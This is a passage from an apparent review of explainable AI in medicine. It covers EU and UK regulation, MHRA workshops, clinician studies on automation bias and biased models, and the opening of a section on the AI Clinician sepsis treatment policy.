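The ruling concerns decisions based "solely" on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. If a doctor reads a recommendation, examines the patient and then chooses the treatment, the decision is not solely automated and this right to an explanation does not normally apply. Under guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, the doctor's involvement counts only if the doctor has the authority and competence to change the outcome and does more than a token check.

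An earlier ruling makes the boundary less certain. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that in the 2023 SCHUFA case, the Court treated a credit score as an automated decision in its own right where another company "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to offer a contract. A patient might similarly argue that a sepsis score was the real decision because doctors at the hospital almost always followed it. It is unclear whether a court would accept this, since doctors can examine the patient and order tests, and may have good reasons of their own for agreeing with an accurate score. The patient's argument would be much stronger if the hospital's records showed that doctors also followed the score when it was plainly wrong.

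The GDPR also gives hospitals a legal reason to keep a doctor involved. A fully automated decision may use health data only with the patient's explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and in either case with suitable safeguards. If a doctor makes the final decision, the hospital avoids these restrictions, but the patient generally loses the right to an explanation of the model's logic. She can still ask for her personal data and have errors in it corrected. To learn the medical reasons for a decision, she depends on her doctor, whose duty to explain the treatment comes mainly from national law.

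Article 86 covers decisions in which a person takes part, but only for the uses on its list. The GDPR right is not limited to listed uses, but it applies only when the decision is solely automated. A patient whose doctor follows an ordinary treatment recommendation will therefore usually have neither right.

White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that proposed amendments to the GDPR were still under negotiation in August 2026.

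### The delay to August 2028

Medical device makers do not yet have to comply with Articles 13 and 14. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the Act, was published in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and took effect three days later. It delays the high-risk requirements for medical devices and other Annex I products by a year, to 2 August 2028. The requirements for Annex III systems start on 2 December 2027. Lawmakers chose these dates because the technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities.

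The starting date for Article 86 is less clear. According to EdLaw's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, the Act's general starting date is still 2 August 2026, and lawmakers did not postpone Article 86. But they did postpone the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk, so a hospital could argue that the right has no systems to apply to until December 2027.

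A provider that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the relevant date can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. A company could therefore launch an opaque model in July 2028 and go on selling it to new hospitals. It would then have a reason to put off major improvements, including an explanation display if adding one counted as a significant change.

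The European Commission, the EU's executive, may also limit these duties before they take effect. The amended AI Act requires it to specify by 2 August 2027 where it can limit the Act's duties, including Articles 13 and 14, because a product law already gives equivalent protection. Its choice may depend on how it reads Article 13, since device law also requires instructions for use. Much of the article duplicates the device rules if it is mainly about documentation, but those rules contain no clear equivalent if it requires outputs that doctors can interpret.

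### The proposal to move medical devices

A separate proposal would go further. The high-risk requirements apply directly to products in Section A of Annex I, which currently includes medical devices, but not to those in Section B. The 2026 amendments moved machinery to Section B and left medical devices in Section A. The *AI Digital Health Newsletter* from MedTech Europe, the device industry's trade association, reports that the European Parliament had wanted to build the AI requirements into product laws, but the Council, which represents the member states' governments, insisted on keeping both sets of rules.

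The Commission had already proposed moving medical devices to Section B in December 2025, as part of a wider reform of device law. The high-risk requirements would then apply only if the Commission adopted a further act imposing them, according to Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation*.

Parliament's public health committee adopted its position on the reform on 3 December 2026, by 28 votes to 3 with 6 abstentions. Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale* reports that the committee wants to remove requirements that appear in both the AI Act and device law, and to have the Commission propose rules tailored to AI devices. The committee also wants hospitals to have rules on documentation and human oversight for high-risk devices. The full Parliament expects to vote between 14 and 17 December and can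 then begin negotiations with the Council. Medical devices therefore remain in Section A for now.

Device makers reasonably complain about duplication, since both laws require risk management, technical documentation and quality systems, but critics worry that other requirements would disappear along with the duplicates. Health Action International warned in *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) that similar amendments, which Parliament considered earlier in the year, would leave AI devices with the "high-risk" label but no meaningful high-risk obligations. The TÜV-Verband, a German association of testing organisations, warned on the day of the committee's vote that exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. Its members have a commercial interest in more testing, but the concern is reasonable for Articles 13 and 14. Device law doesn't specifically require that doctors be able to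 interpret an AI system's output or remain aware of automation bias, so after a move to Section B those protections would depend on the Commission writing them into the new rules.

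## The UK regulator's workshops on explainability

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices in Great Britain, where the AI Act and the EU's 2017 device regulation do not apply. It does so under regulations from 2002, which contain no specific rule on opaque models. In October 2022 the agency published a roadmap for reforming its approach to medical software, which included a work package on the interpretability of AI called Project Glass Box. The MHRA thought that existing requirements took too little account of whether people can interpret an AI system and how this affects safety, and it planned to address this with guidance.

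The project has produced little that manufacturers must follow. In 2024 the MHRA and its US and Canadian counterparts issued joint, non-binding transparency principles. In March 2025 participants in an MHRA workshop were still recommending that the agency consider developing explainability criteria for different groups of users. The workshop discussions are more informative, because the MHRA showed actual explanations to doctors and regulators and recorded their reactions.

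### Three models for predicting heart attacks

*Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (Alattal, Khoshravan Azar and colleagues, 2025) reports on an expert working group that the MHRA convened. Its 18 named members included five people from the MHRA, three data scientists from Brunel University and several people from NHS bodies and hospitals. Two came from companies, Roche and the health-app developer Healthily, and the list includes no patient organisation.

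The group judged three models over four workshops. The models predict whether someone is at high risk of a heart attack, and the Brunel team trained them on 10,000 synthetic records that imitate real ones from general practice.

| Model | High-risk patients found | Low-risk patients correctly cleared | High-risk ratings that were correct | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 78% | 85% | 46% | 0.90 |
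| Random forest | 83% | 97% | 83% | 0.96 |
| Neural network | 75% | 85% | 43% | 0.80 |

The neural network was the most opaque of the three and the least accurate. The regulators said a simpler model might be more suitable if it performed comparably. The clinicians cared more about overall performance and regulatory approval than about technical details.

The team then showed the group global explanations, which describe how a model behaves across all patients. These ranked each model's inputs by importance. A variable called "angina heart attack" came first in two models and second in the third. In the logistic regression it multiplied the odds of a heart attack by 53. A figure that large is a good reason to check whether the input partly records the outcome being predicted. Developers can use global explanations to catch such problems. Living in the North East of England was fifth on the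 same list and roughly doubled the odds, but a doctor cannot do much with that information.

Age was the most important input to the random forest but was missing from the logistic regression's top five. The regulators took such differences as a reason to assess several models before choosing one. This is sensible, but part of the difference may come from how the team ranked the inputs. For a quantity such as age, the odds ratio measures the effect of one extra unit. If each year multiplied the odds by 1.07, age would rank far below a yes-or-no diagnosis, although 30 years would multiply the odds by more than seven.

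For individual patients, the team used LIME, a post-hoc method that produces local explanations. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of a patient's record, runs the opaque model on each, and fits a simple model to the results, with the copies closest to the original counting most. The simple model's weights become the feature-importance scores. Because the alterations are random, the scores can vary between runs, so the team ran LIME 20 times for each example.

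In both examples the group saw, the neural network gave its answer a probability of 97%. One answer was correct, but the other was a false alarm about a patient over 75 with an irregular heartbeat, kidney disease and a previous stroke. The group considered these clinically valid reasons for concern, so neither the explanation nor the probability would have helped a doctor spot the mistake. The clinicians also found LIME's bar charts hard to interpret, though the data scientists had thought them simple.

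The last method was a counterfactual explanation, which listed the changes that would move a high-risk patient into the low-risk group. For one patient, these included removing angina, type 2 diabetes and erectile dysfunction, and making the patient younger. The experts objected that nobody can change a patient's age. Erectile dysfunction presents another problem because it can be a sign of diseased blood vessels. A drug that relieves the symptom might change the model's input without making a heart attack less likely.

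### Eight clinicians change their minds

Alattal and colleagues also ran a pilot study with eight practising clinicians from outside the group. Each assessed ten synthetic patients, five of them high-risk, and named the factors that mattered most. After each assessment, they saw the neural network's prediction, its confidence and the explanations, and could revise their diagnosis.

At first, most clinicians were correct for six of the ten patients, including all five at high risk but only one of the five at low risk. The network was correct for eight. Clinicians then switched to the network's answer in five of the six cases where they had disagreed with it. Their accuracy improved, mainly because they stopped overestimating the risk for low-risk patients.

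They also followed the network when it wrongly rated a high-risk patient as low-risk. Most had assessed this patient correctly beforehand, and four had cited diabetes, erectile dysfunction and slight excess weight. The explanation emphasised that the patient had no angina, irregular heartbeat or kidney disease. Those absences may well have produced the low score, but they were not a reason to disregard the diabetes. The regulators saw the switch as a sign of automation bias or poorly calibrated trust. The switch matters more than one error in ten would suggest, because missing a patient who will have a heart attack is usually worse than worrying a healthy one.

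All the clinicians reported that the explanations made them more confident. However, they saw the prediction and the explanations together, and no comparison group saw the prediction alone. The pilot therefore cannot show whether the explanations changed anyone's mind, or whether "low risk, 97%" without an explanation would have had the same effect.

The paper cautiously recommends that developers prefer simple models that do the job, compare several, and have clinicians judge whether the most influential inputs make medical sense. It also recommends that counterfactual explanations leave out things a patient cannot change, and that clinicians be trained in when to disregard the software. Clinicians wanted a short briefing, before first using the software, on the data and medical considerations behind it. The regulators wanted to know how a model behaved overall, which groups of patients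 it served badly, and whether doctors could use the explanations safely. They showed little interest in why it reached a particular decision.

### The AI Airlock workshop

The MHRA returned to the subject on 18 March 2025 with an online workshop in its AI Airlock, a programme in which the agency and companies use real products to explore regulatory problems. The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops* summarises the discussion and states that it is not formal policy.

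Participants agreed that different people need different explanations. Developers have to find and fix faults, and regulators need proof that the product is safe and works as it should. Clinicians want to know whether a suggestion fits accepted medical practice. Patients mostly do not want technical details, but they need a readable account of how a decision about their health came about so that they can give informed consent. Behaviour explanations can help developers and regulators a good deal, but clinicians and patients want something closer to a clinical justification, which a more readable chart of influential inputs would not provide.

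Participants in the workshop matched global explanations to regulators and local ones to clinicians, much as the earlier group had. They worried that too much detail could overwhelm users and too little could encourage blind trust. They favoured screens that open with a summary and let the user "drill down". One participant suggested that a little knowledge of AI might make users overconfident.

The MHRA also reported a warning from its earlier work that explanation methods often add another layer for someone to interpret without revealing how the model works, which complicates the decision process and makes human error more likely. Participants pointed out that LIME and SHAP rely on models of their own, which also need explaining. They were wary of using one AI system to check another, because if the two disagree, someone still has to work out which is right, and both may be wrong.

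### Three explanations of a cancer treatment tool

The workshop's test case was OncoFlow, a system that suggests cancer treatments. It combines large language models with rule-based extraction. One component extracts facts from the patient's records, and a second matches them to treatments using sources such as national guidelines, clinical trials and lists of approved drugs. The system produces a structured summary of the patient and a set of treatment options. Participants discussed it as an aid to the meetings where specialists plan a patient's care.

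Workshop participants considered three ways of explaining the system. The first was a written explainability statement, which describes in plain language what information the system uses and how it reaches its suggestions. This general behaviour explanation is the same for every patient, so it cannot justify giving a particular person a drug. Participants found that current statements often lack detail about how users will interpret them, and suggested a template endorsed by the MHRA.

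The second was a display of "model reasoning", a flowchart from the patient's data to the recommendation. For example, the system might find a pathology report showing that a breast cancer is HER2-positive, meaning that its cells carry a large amount of a certain protein, and cite a guideline that recommends trastuzumab, a drug that targets this protein. A doctor can open and check both documents. Of the three explanations, only this one can serve as a clinical justification.

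The flowchart may still be incomplete. Trastuzumab can damage the heart, so the doctor also needs to know if the system found no recent heart test. Participants agreed that the display must make such omissions clear, and noted that a system working from the health record may miss the patient's preferences and social circumstances. The flowchart may also not be a faithful behaviour explanation. The developer can record each step where OncoFlow applies fixed rules, as MYCIN's designers did, but when OncoFlow uses a language model, the steps the model writes out may not match how it reached its answer. That matters less to a doctor who has checked the guideline than to a developer looking for a fault.

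The third approach used feature scores, presented in a SHAP chart that showed how changes in the wording of clinical reports affected the information the system extracted. This is purely a behaviour explanation, and it concerns the reading of the report rather than the choice of treatment. It could be very useful to a developer. If the chart showed that the extracted HER2 result depended on a heading in one hospital's report template, the developer would know that the system might fail elsewhere. But the scores contain no medical reason for prescribing trastuzumab, and participants were concerned that statistically derived factors might not match clinical reasoning.

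### A standard that permits opacity

Manufacturers already have some guidance on what to do when a model cannot be fully explained. Under ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, manufacturers identify what could go wrong, estimate how likely and serious the harm would be, reduce the risk, and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. BS/AAMI 34971, published in 2023, applies this process to machine learning.

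According to the MHRA, BS/AAMI 34971 defines explainability as an AI system's ability to present the important factors behind a decision in a way people can understand. Where possible, the explanation should include feature weightings. For example, the manufacturer of a model that uses blood pressure and cholesterol would show how much each one counts. Like most official definitions, this one covers only behaviour explanations.

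If the system is too opaque to explain fully, the manufacturer should justify the opacity and reduce the risk it creates. It might argue that no readable model performed as well, test the device on more groups of patients, and require a doctor to confirm each result. This approach reasonably treats opacity as one hazard among several. However, a doctor's confirmation is only a safeguard if the doctor can detect errors, and workshop participants questioned how people would do that in practice.

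### Rudin's stricter rule

Cynthia Rudin would require a stronger justification for using opaque models. In the 2019 journal version of her paper against explaining black boxes, she proposes that nobody should deploy an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. As a weaker alternative, she suggests requiring organisations that introduce opaque models to report the accuracy of interpretable methods on the same problem.

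Her argument depends on such models usually being available. Many models can often fit the same data about equally well, and a large set of good models probably includes one that people can read. Developers may have to work hard to find it. But once they can read a model, they can see faults in the data and correct them in the next version, so interpretability may eventually improve accuracy. The MHRA's summary of its earlier work goes further and calls the idea that interpretability must come at the cost of accuracy "a myth".

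The main reply is that a good interpretable model may not exist for every problem, and patients are worse off if regulators insist on one. The heart-attack models show how large the effect could be. Their published results imply that about 14% of the people in the data were high-risk. Among 1,000 people at that rate, the logistic regression would miss about 31 of the 140 at high risk and raise about 130 false alarms, while the random forest would miss about 24 and raise about 26. If those figures held for real patients, choosing the simpler model would be hard to defend.

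Rudin could answer that logistic regression is only one of the interpretable options. The additive model that Caruana and colleagues built for pneumonia slightly outperformed a random forest, and Alattal and colleagues did not test a model of that kind. Her rule would exclude the neural network anyway, since the logistic regression matched or beat it on every measure in the table. Her weaker proposal seems more practical, because it would give regulators the comparison they need to judge a manufacturer's justification for an opaque model without requiring them to decide in advance how much accuracy to give up for an explanation.

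### The National Commission

In September 2025 the MHRA set up an independent National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, whose evidence included insights from the AI Airlock. The Commission published 44 recommendations a year later. The MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) describes the main ones, which are mostly about performance in use. New models would start under close supervision and receive fuller authorisation as evidence accumulated. Devices would be monitored throughout their working lives, the public could look up safety information about particular devices, and the MHRA would have stronger enforcement powers. The Commission also proposed a proportionate way to tell patients when AI is involved in their care. None of these main recommendations would require a product to explain an individual output.

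This emphasis fits what members of the public said in workshops held by the Health Foundation, a charity. Accuracy was the top priority for the 78 participants, and they considered human oversight a critical condition for using AI.

Other recommendations concern the people who use the software. Mills & Reeve's *AI In Healthcare* (2026) expects manufacturers to provide more information through model cards and labels that change with the product. It also describes the Commission's concern about "liability sinks", where clinicians and hospitals take the blame for errors that the AI system or the wider organisation helped to cause. The clinicians in the pilot who gave up a correct diagnosis could easily have been blamed in this way. Mondaq's *Regulating AI In Healthcare* lists staff training and contracts that clearly divide responsibilities between manufacturers and healthcare providers among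 the recommendations.

The MHRA's *What the National Commission’s recommendations mean for you* (2026) confirms that the government accepted the recommendations in October 2026. Their acceptance did not change the law. The MHRA promised draft guidance by December on how manufacturers should manage changes to AI devices, and a full implementation plan in spring 2027.

It will also consult on which AI products count as devices. *Safe, Fast and Trusted*, published by the technology trade association techUK, reports that the Commission wants clarity on when certain low-risk decision-support tools do not count as devices. If the MHRA decided this partly by whether a clinician can review the basis of the advice, as US law does, explanations would help determine whether British software needs device regulation. If it considered only the severity of possible harm, explanations would be one safety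 measure among others.

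## What human-factors researchers ask of explanations, and an experiment with biased models

Human factors, also called ergonomics, is the study of how people interact with their equipment, colleagues and surroundings at work. Aviation, the military and the energy industry have long used it to make dangerous work safer. Regulators usually ask whether a developer has explained its software, while human-factors researchers ask whether the explanation improves clinicians' decisions. They need experiments with clinicians to find out.

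### The clinician, the software and the ward

The Chartered Institute of Ergonomics and Human Factors (CIEHF), a British professional body, applied this approach to medicine in a white paper, *Human Factors and Ergonomics in Healthcare AI* (2021). Mark Sujan, who led the work, and his colleagues want developers and regulators to assess the clinician, the software and the work setting together, because patient outcomes depend on how the three interact.

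One of their examples is Google's eye-disease model, which could not grade many images in Thailand. It rejected photographs that human readers could still interpret. Staff spent extra time retaking them, patients waited longer, and some received referrals they did not need. Backlogs built up whenever the internet connection slowed. Nobody could have predicted these problems from the model's accuracy on stored images, and a better explanation of its output would not have prevented them.

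New software can also remove a safeguard by accident. If an infusion pump calculates its own dose, a hospital may stop having a second nurse check the calculation, and the nurses lose a chance for teaching and discussion.

Explanation is one of the white paper's eight principles, which also include workload, training and situation awareness (knowing what is happening to the patient and what is likely to happen next). Software should explain its behaviour and let users question it, to reduce automation bias and to support trust, although these two aims conflict when the advice is wrong.

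Sujan and colleagues doubt that a fixed list of influential inputs is a sufficient explanation, partly because people may mistake correlations for causes. They would rather treat explanation as a conversation. In their example, a program labels a picture as a fish, and the user suspects that it has only recognised the sea anemones in the background. The user asks what the program would predict without the anemones, and it still predicts a fish. A doctor could question a diagnosis in the same way, by changing one finding and seeing whether the output changes.

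In 2022, an international group of experts agreed on DECIDE-AI, a guideline for reporting early studies in which AI advice affects real patients. Researchers who follow it report how often clinicians agreed with the software, why they did not follow its advice, and whether the advice changed their minds. They also describe what users saw on the screen, what training users had, and how users' performance changed with experience.

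The DECIDE-AI guideline has no item on whether the model is interpretable. The experts discussed interpretability at length but left it out because there was no generally accepted way to measure it, and some argued that an output can be clinically valuable without it. They also left out trust because it was hard to measure. A research team can therefore follow DECIDE-AI without explaining its model, but it must report what clinicians did with the advice.

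### What intensive-care staff wanted

Clark, Wragg and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Requirements of Clinicians for Explainable AI Decision Support Systems*, interviewed three doctors and four nurses who worked in intensive care at a Bristol hospital. Much of the discussion was about when a patient is ready to move to an ordinary ward.

The participants preferred evidence to being told what to do. One doctor was "really uncomfortable being recommended an action" and preferred to see the data and then decide. Another would trust a list of factors supporting discharge more than a statement that the patient could go. Participants asked for a short summary with more detail on request, inside the systems they already used. One doctor suggested sorting problems by organ, so the screen could show, for example, that problems with a patient's brain and circulation were delaying discharge.

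Some of what clinicians rely on is hard to capture in a database. Doctors stand at the end of the bed and look at the patient. Someone with delirium may need constant attention to stay safe, even if their blood pressure is good. Staff are slower to discharge a patient who has already come back from the ward several times, and they consider whether the ward will have enough nurses at the weekend. Clark and colleagues recommend that developers present explanations alongside this kind of information.

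Most of these requests are for clinical justification. A developer could appear to meet them by explaining the model's behaviour instead, because a list of "factors that support discharge" can look identical on a screen to a list of "inputs that raised the discharge score". In the pneumonia project, asthma would have appeared on the second list and looked like a reason to send the patient home.

The participants also discussed how software might mislead them. One worried that a doctor who sees three options may not think of a fourth, a risk that remains when developers follow the FDA's preference for lists. Another did not expect wrong advice to be much of a problem, because the team would note it and "respectfully ignore it". The seven participants, none of them consultants, spoke in group sessions of about 35 minutes and cannot represent the whole profession. But the belief that clinicians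 will ignore bad advice is common, and much of the law on decision support depends on it.

### Heat maps from deliberately biased models

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested that belief in a randomised study published in the medical journal JAMA in 2023. According to The Hospitalist, the participants were 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. In an online survey, each assessed nine patients with acute respiratory failure, using the patient's symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause.

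According to Miliard, in *JAMA research*, the clinicians first assessed two patients without help, to establish their baseline accuracy. They then assessed six with AI predictions, three from a standard model and three from a biased one. In the remaining case they had advice from a hypothetical colleague. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see an explanation with each AI prediction and 231 to see the prediction alone.

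The explanations were heat maps laid over the X-ray. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one of the biased models, which rated pneumonia as likely if the patient was 80 or older. The researchers had trained it to predict age, so its heat maps highlighted signs of age such as low bone density. The researchers expected clinicians to notice that the model was relying on bones instead of lungs and to disregard its advice.

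Baseline accuracy was 73%. The table adds the reported changes to that figure.

| Help from the software | Change in percentage points | Resulting accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model, prediction only | +2.9 | about 76% |
| Standard model, prediction and heat map | +4.4 | about 77% |
| Biased model, prediction only | −11.3 | about 62% |
| Biased model, prediction and heat map | −9.1 | about 64% |

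Clinicians who saw the heat maps recovered only about 2 of the 11 percentage points of accuracy lost to the biased advice, and the researchers concluded that the explanations had not mitigated the harm. If the maps had enabled clinicians to recognise and ignore that advice, accuracy would have returned to about 73%. The maps were associated with a similar difference, 1.5 points, when the advice came from the standard model, so clinicians do not seem to have used them to tell good advice from bad. Most of the lost accuracy came from clinicians diagnosing conditions that the patients did not have.

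The maps correctly showed that the model relied on irrelevant parts of the image, so they were not misleading explanations of the kind Rudin criticises. To benefit from them, a clinician had to work out that colour over the spine meant the model was responding to something other than lung disease, and then reject a plausible diagnosis, since pneumonia is common in very old people. Healthcare Dive reports that nearly 67% of the participants did not know that AI models could be systematically biased. Training might therefore help, and the researchers suggested that a description in words might work better than an image.

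The study has limits. The participants were younger than average and answered a web survey, with no real patient to examine. Radiologists might have understood the maps better than clinicians who mainly make treatment decisions. Half of the AI-assisted cases also used a biased model, far more than a hospital would knowingly accept. But the researchers deliberately made the bias obvious, and clinicians would probably find a subtler one harder to catch.

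The results are strong evidence against relying on heat maps as a safeguard, but they apply less directly to the FDA's exemption for software whose basis clinicians can review. The exemption does not cover software that analyses X-rays, which is regulated as a device in the United States. Exempt software works from information such as diagnoses and test results, so its developer can name the influential inputs in words. A doctor who read "age over 80" as the main reason for a pneumonia diagnosis would understand it at once, though she might still follow the advice.

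### Written explanations for antidepressants and antibiotics

*How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021) reports a test of written explanations with 220 US clinicians, most of them psychiatrists. The clinicians chose antidepressants for hypothetical patients, sometimes with a recommendation that they believed came from a machine-learning model. The researchers had deliberately made one in three recommendations wrong. Five experts had rated each drug for each patient as 0, 0.5 or 1, where 1 was the best choice.

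The clinicians averaged 0.357 on their own and 0.356 with the recommendations, although they would have scored 0.667 by always taking the top recommendation. Correct advice did not significantly improve their choices, while wrong advice lowered the average to 0.299. The researchers also compared different explanations:

- A feature-based explanation named four aspects of the patient's history that had contributed to the prediction. With wrong advice, clinicians who saw this type scored 0.262, the lowest result in the experiment and significantly below their unaided score.
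- A heuristic-based explanation gave prescribing rules from two experts, such as preferring a sedating drug for a patient with insomnia. With wrong advice, clinicians scored 0.327.

The feature-based version is a behaviour explanation, while the expert rules are closer to a clinical justification. The ranges of uncertainty around the two scores overlap, so the difference may be chance and does not establish that medical reasons protect clinicians better. The experiment does show that putting a behaviour explanation into words does not make it safe.

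Clinicians coped better with wrong advice in *The impact of artificial intelligence-driven decision support on uncertain antimicrobial prescribing*, a British study published in 2025. It involved 42 clinicians from 23 hospitals who regularly dealt with antibiotic prescribing, a third of them specialists in infectious diseases. Each decided whether 12 hypothetical patients could switch from intravenous to oral antibiotics, with AI advice for some cases and only the usual information for others. Many decisions were the same either way, and the clinicians could identify and ignore incorrect advice. Where the software made a statistically detectable difference, it made them more likely to keep the patient on intravenous treatment.

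The clinicians could consult explanations alongside the advice, but did so only 9% of the time. They probably recognised the wrong advice mainly from their own knowledge of infections. This cannot be confirmed from the study, because it compared advice accompanied by explanations with no advice. The researchers expect explanations to play a minor role at the point of care, and think that adoption will depend on ease of use and on trust built mainly through clinical evidence.

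This result is also a problem for the idea of explanation as a conversation, because clinicians who rarely open an explanation are unlikely to spend time questioning one. But they may have had little reason to open explanations in cases they already understood, and they might use them more when the advice surprised them.

### What explanations add to a prediction

To measure the effect of an explanation, researchers have to compare a prediction shown with the explanation to the same prediction shown alone. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) made this comparison with nine sonographers and a doctor training in obstetrics. The participants estimated fetal age from ultrasound images, first unaided, then with a model's estimate, and finally with an explanation as well. The explanation compared parts of the scan with parts of images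 from the model's training data, much as a clinician might say that a fetus looks like a 30-week one they have seen.

The participants' average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the model's estimate, and to 14.3 with the explanation, but the second drop was not statistically significant. Everyone completed the stages in the same order, so practice may also have contributed. The model's own average error was 9.4 days, so the participants would have done better on average by copying it. They do not normally judge the age of a fetus by eye.

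The effect of the explanations varied a good deal between participants, some of whom became more accurate and others less. Those who found the explanations helpful tended to be the ones who improved, but nothing the researchers knew beforehand, including participants' experience and attitudes to AI, predicted who would improve. A hospital therefore could not have used these characteristics to choose which staff should see the explanations.

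Nicolson and colleagues also measured "appropriate reliance", meaning relying on the model when its estimate is better than the clinician's own and not when it is worse. This is more useful than asking people whether they trust the software, because both following bad advice and rejecting good advice count as failures. Appropriate reliance was 65.8% with the estimate alone and 69.2% with the explanation, again not a significant difference. However, participants became slightly but significantly more confident.

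A systematic review of medical imaging, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), rated only eight of its 51 studies at low risk of bias. In one of these, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with an AI prediction and to 88.5% when a heat map was added, but the gain from the heat map was not statistically significant. In another, 118 people without medical expertise understood and trusted counterfactual explanations more than two types that highlight the influential parts of an image. This is a reason to test counterfactual explanations with doctors, but it does not show that they improve anyone's decisions.

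In studies that measure the effects of predictions and explanations separately, clinicians benefit mainly from accurate predictions, and explanations add little, if anything. Experiments with 10 or 35 participants could easily miss a modest benefit. Even so, regulators can cite little evidence that requiring explanations will make clinicians more accurate.

### Can an explanation vouch for one decision?

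Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, had already argued that current methods could not provide this kind of reassurance. They describe ways explanations fail and how these failures cause problems in decisions about individual patients. They recommend rigorous validation instead of explanations, both on the developer's own data and elsewhere, and caution against requiring models in clinical use to be explainable.

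Nicolson and colleagues point out that a heat map shows which part of an image influenced a model's output, but not which feature in that part. If a patient has pneumonia and the map highlights the infected part of the lung, the model may have detected the infection or a tube that doctors often insert in very ill patients. The map could look the same either way. Conversely, a strange map does not prove that the patient is well, because a model that relies on bone density will sometimes be right about an 80-year-old.

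Validation can't show that an individual decision is correct either, since some patients the ImmunoScore rated as low-risk had sepsis. But a validation study at least gives the doctor a measured error rate, and developers rarely have a comparable figure for how often their explanations mislead people. The lack of such a figure seems to be the strongest argument against requiring explanations.

### Finding faults across many patients

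Defenders of explanations reply that developers and auditors can use them to find faults before a model reaches patients. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* (2024) gives the example of a model that predicted deaths in intensive care from a very large set of recorded variables. Researchers who examined how it worked found that a visit from a priest was a strong predictor of imminent death. The prediction could become wrong if the hospital changed its arrangements for religious visits, even if patients' illnesses stayed the same. Other researchers used heat maps and similar methods to show that models for detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays relied on spurious cues.

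A developer can also look for patterns across many cases. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* (2025) recommends finding the most influential inputs separately for correct alarms, false alarms, correct all-clears and missed cases, and comparing their frequencies and average values. If age dominated the false alarms for pneumonia but not the correct ones, the developer would have good reason to suspect the kind of bias that Jabbour's team created. The groups can overlap, so the developer would still need to investigate to diagnose the fault.

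The heat maps that failed to help clinicians would probably have been useful for this purpose. A developer who saw hundreds of maps with colour over the bones could check whether the predictions varied with age, and then retrain the model. The clinicians saw only three cases from a biased model, had to diagnose each one, and could not change the software.

This reply is compatible with much of the criticism. Ghassemi would use explanations to audit models, but in her paper she objects to relying on them for individual patients. The disagreement matters most for regulators, who could require developers to search for faults with these methods and report what they find, without requiring them to show every clinician a heat map.

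### Designing and testing better displays

The experiments mostly tested simple, fixed explanations, so a better design might still help clinicians. Jabbour's biased model would suit the kind of questioning that Sujan and colleagues propose. If a doctor could hide the bones in the X-ray and see the pneumonia rating fall sharply, she would not have to interpret a heat map. She would need time, and the software would need to rate altered images reliably even though they differ from its training data.

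A less demanding design would combine the short summary that the Bristol staff wanted with a warning when there is reason to doubt the advice in a particular case. For example, the screen could show that the model was trained on few patients over 80, or that a scan from last week contradicts the suggested diagnosis. Such a warning gives the clinician a specific reason to hesitate, which a list of influential inputs does not. It would help only if it were rare enough that clinicians kept reading it.

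Any new display needs to be tested with some wrong advice, because if all the advice is correct, developers cannot tell whether clinicians are judging it better or just following it more often. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026) describes another check. In ten cases, the researchers kept the model's recommended dose but, without telling the doctors, shuffled the explanation so that it attached the wrong contributions to the patient's features. If doctors accept a dose just as readily with shuffled reasons, they are probably not using the explanation to check it. Because clinicians respond so differently to the same display, a convincing test would need far more participants than the ten in the ultrasound study.

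## The AI Clinician, a treatment policy learned from hospital records

Most of the software in the earlier cases predicts a patient's diagnosis or risk and leaves the choice of treatment to the clinician. A treatment policy recommends the treatment itself, and makes a new recommendation each time the patient's condition changes. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) introduced a well-known example, the AI Clinician, which recommends doses for intensive-care patients with sepsis for each four-hour period.

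Sepsis can lower blood pressure so far that the organs no longer get enough blood. Doctors raise the pressure with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. Too much of either can damage the organs, and doctors disagree about how much to give and when to start. A patient may die weeks after a long series of these decisions, so it is hard to tell which ones affected the outcome.

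### States, actions, rewards and values

Reinforcement learning is a form of machine learning for sequences of decisions. A program that plays a game can learn by trial and error, but nobody could let a program experiment on patients with sepsis. The AI Clinician therefore learned from records of what doctors had done. The method uses five basic terms:

- A state summarises the patient's condition at one moment.
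- An action is a treatment choice, here a dose of fluid together with a dose of vasopressor.
- A reward is a number that tells the program how good an outcome is.
- A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state.
- The value of an action is the total reward the program expects if the patient gets that action now and the policy decides everything afterwards.

For an action a in a state s, the value is

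Q(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [ R(s′) + γ V(s′) ]

where the sum runs over every state s′ the patient could be in at the next step. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of reaching that state, R(s′) is the reward on arrival, and V(s′) is the value of being there if doctors follow the policy from then on. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. Komorowski and colleagues set it at 0.99, so a late death counted almost as much as an early one.

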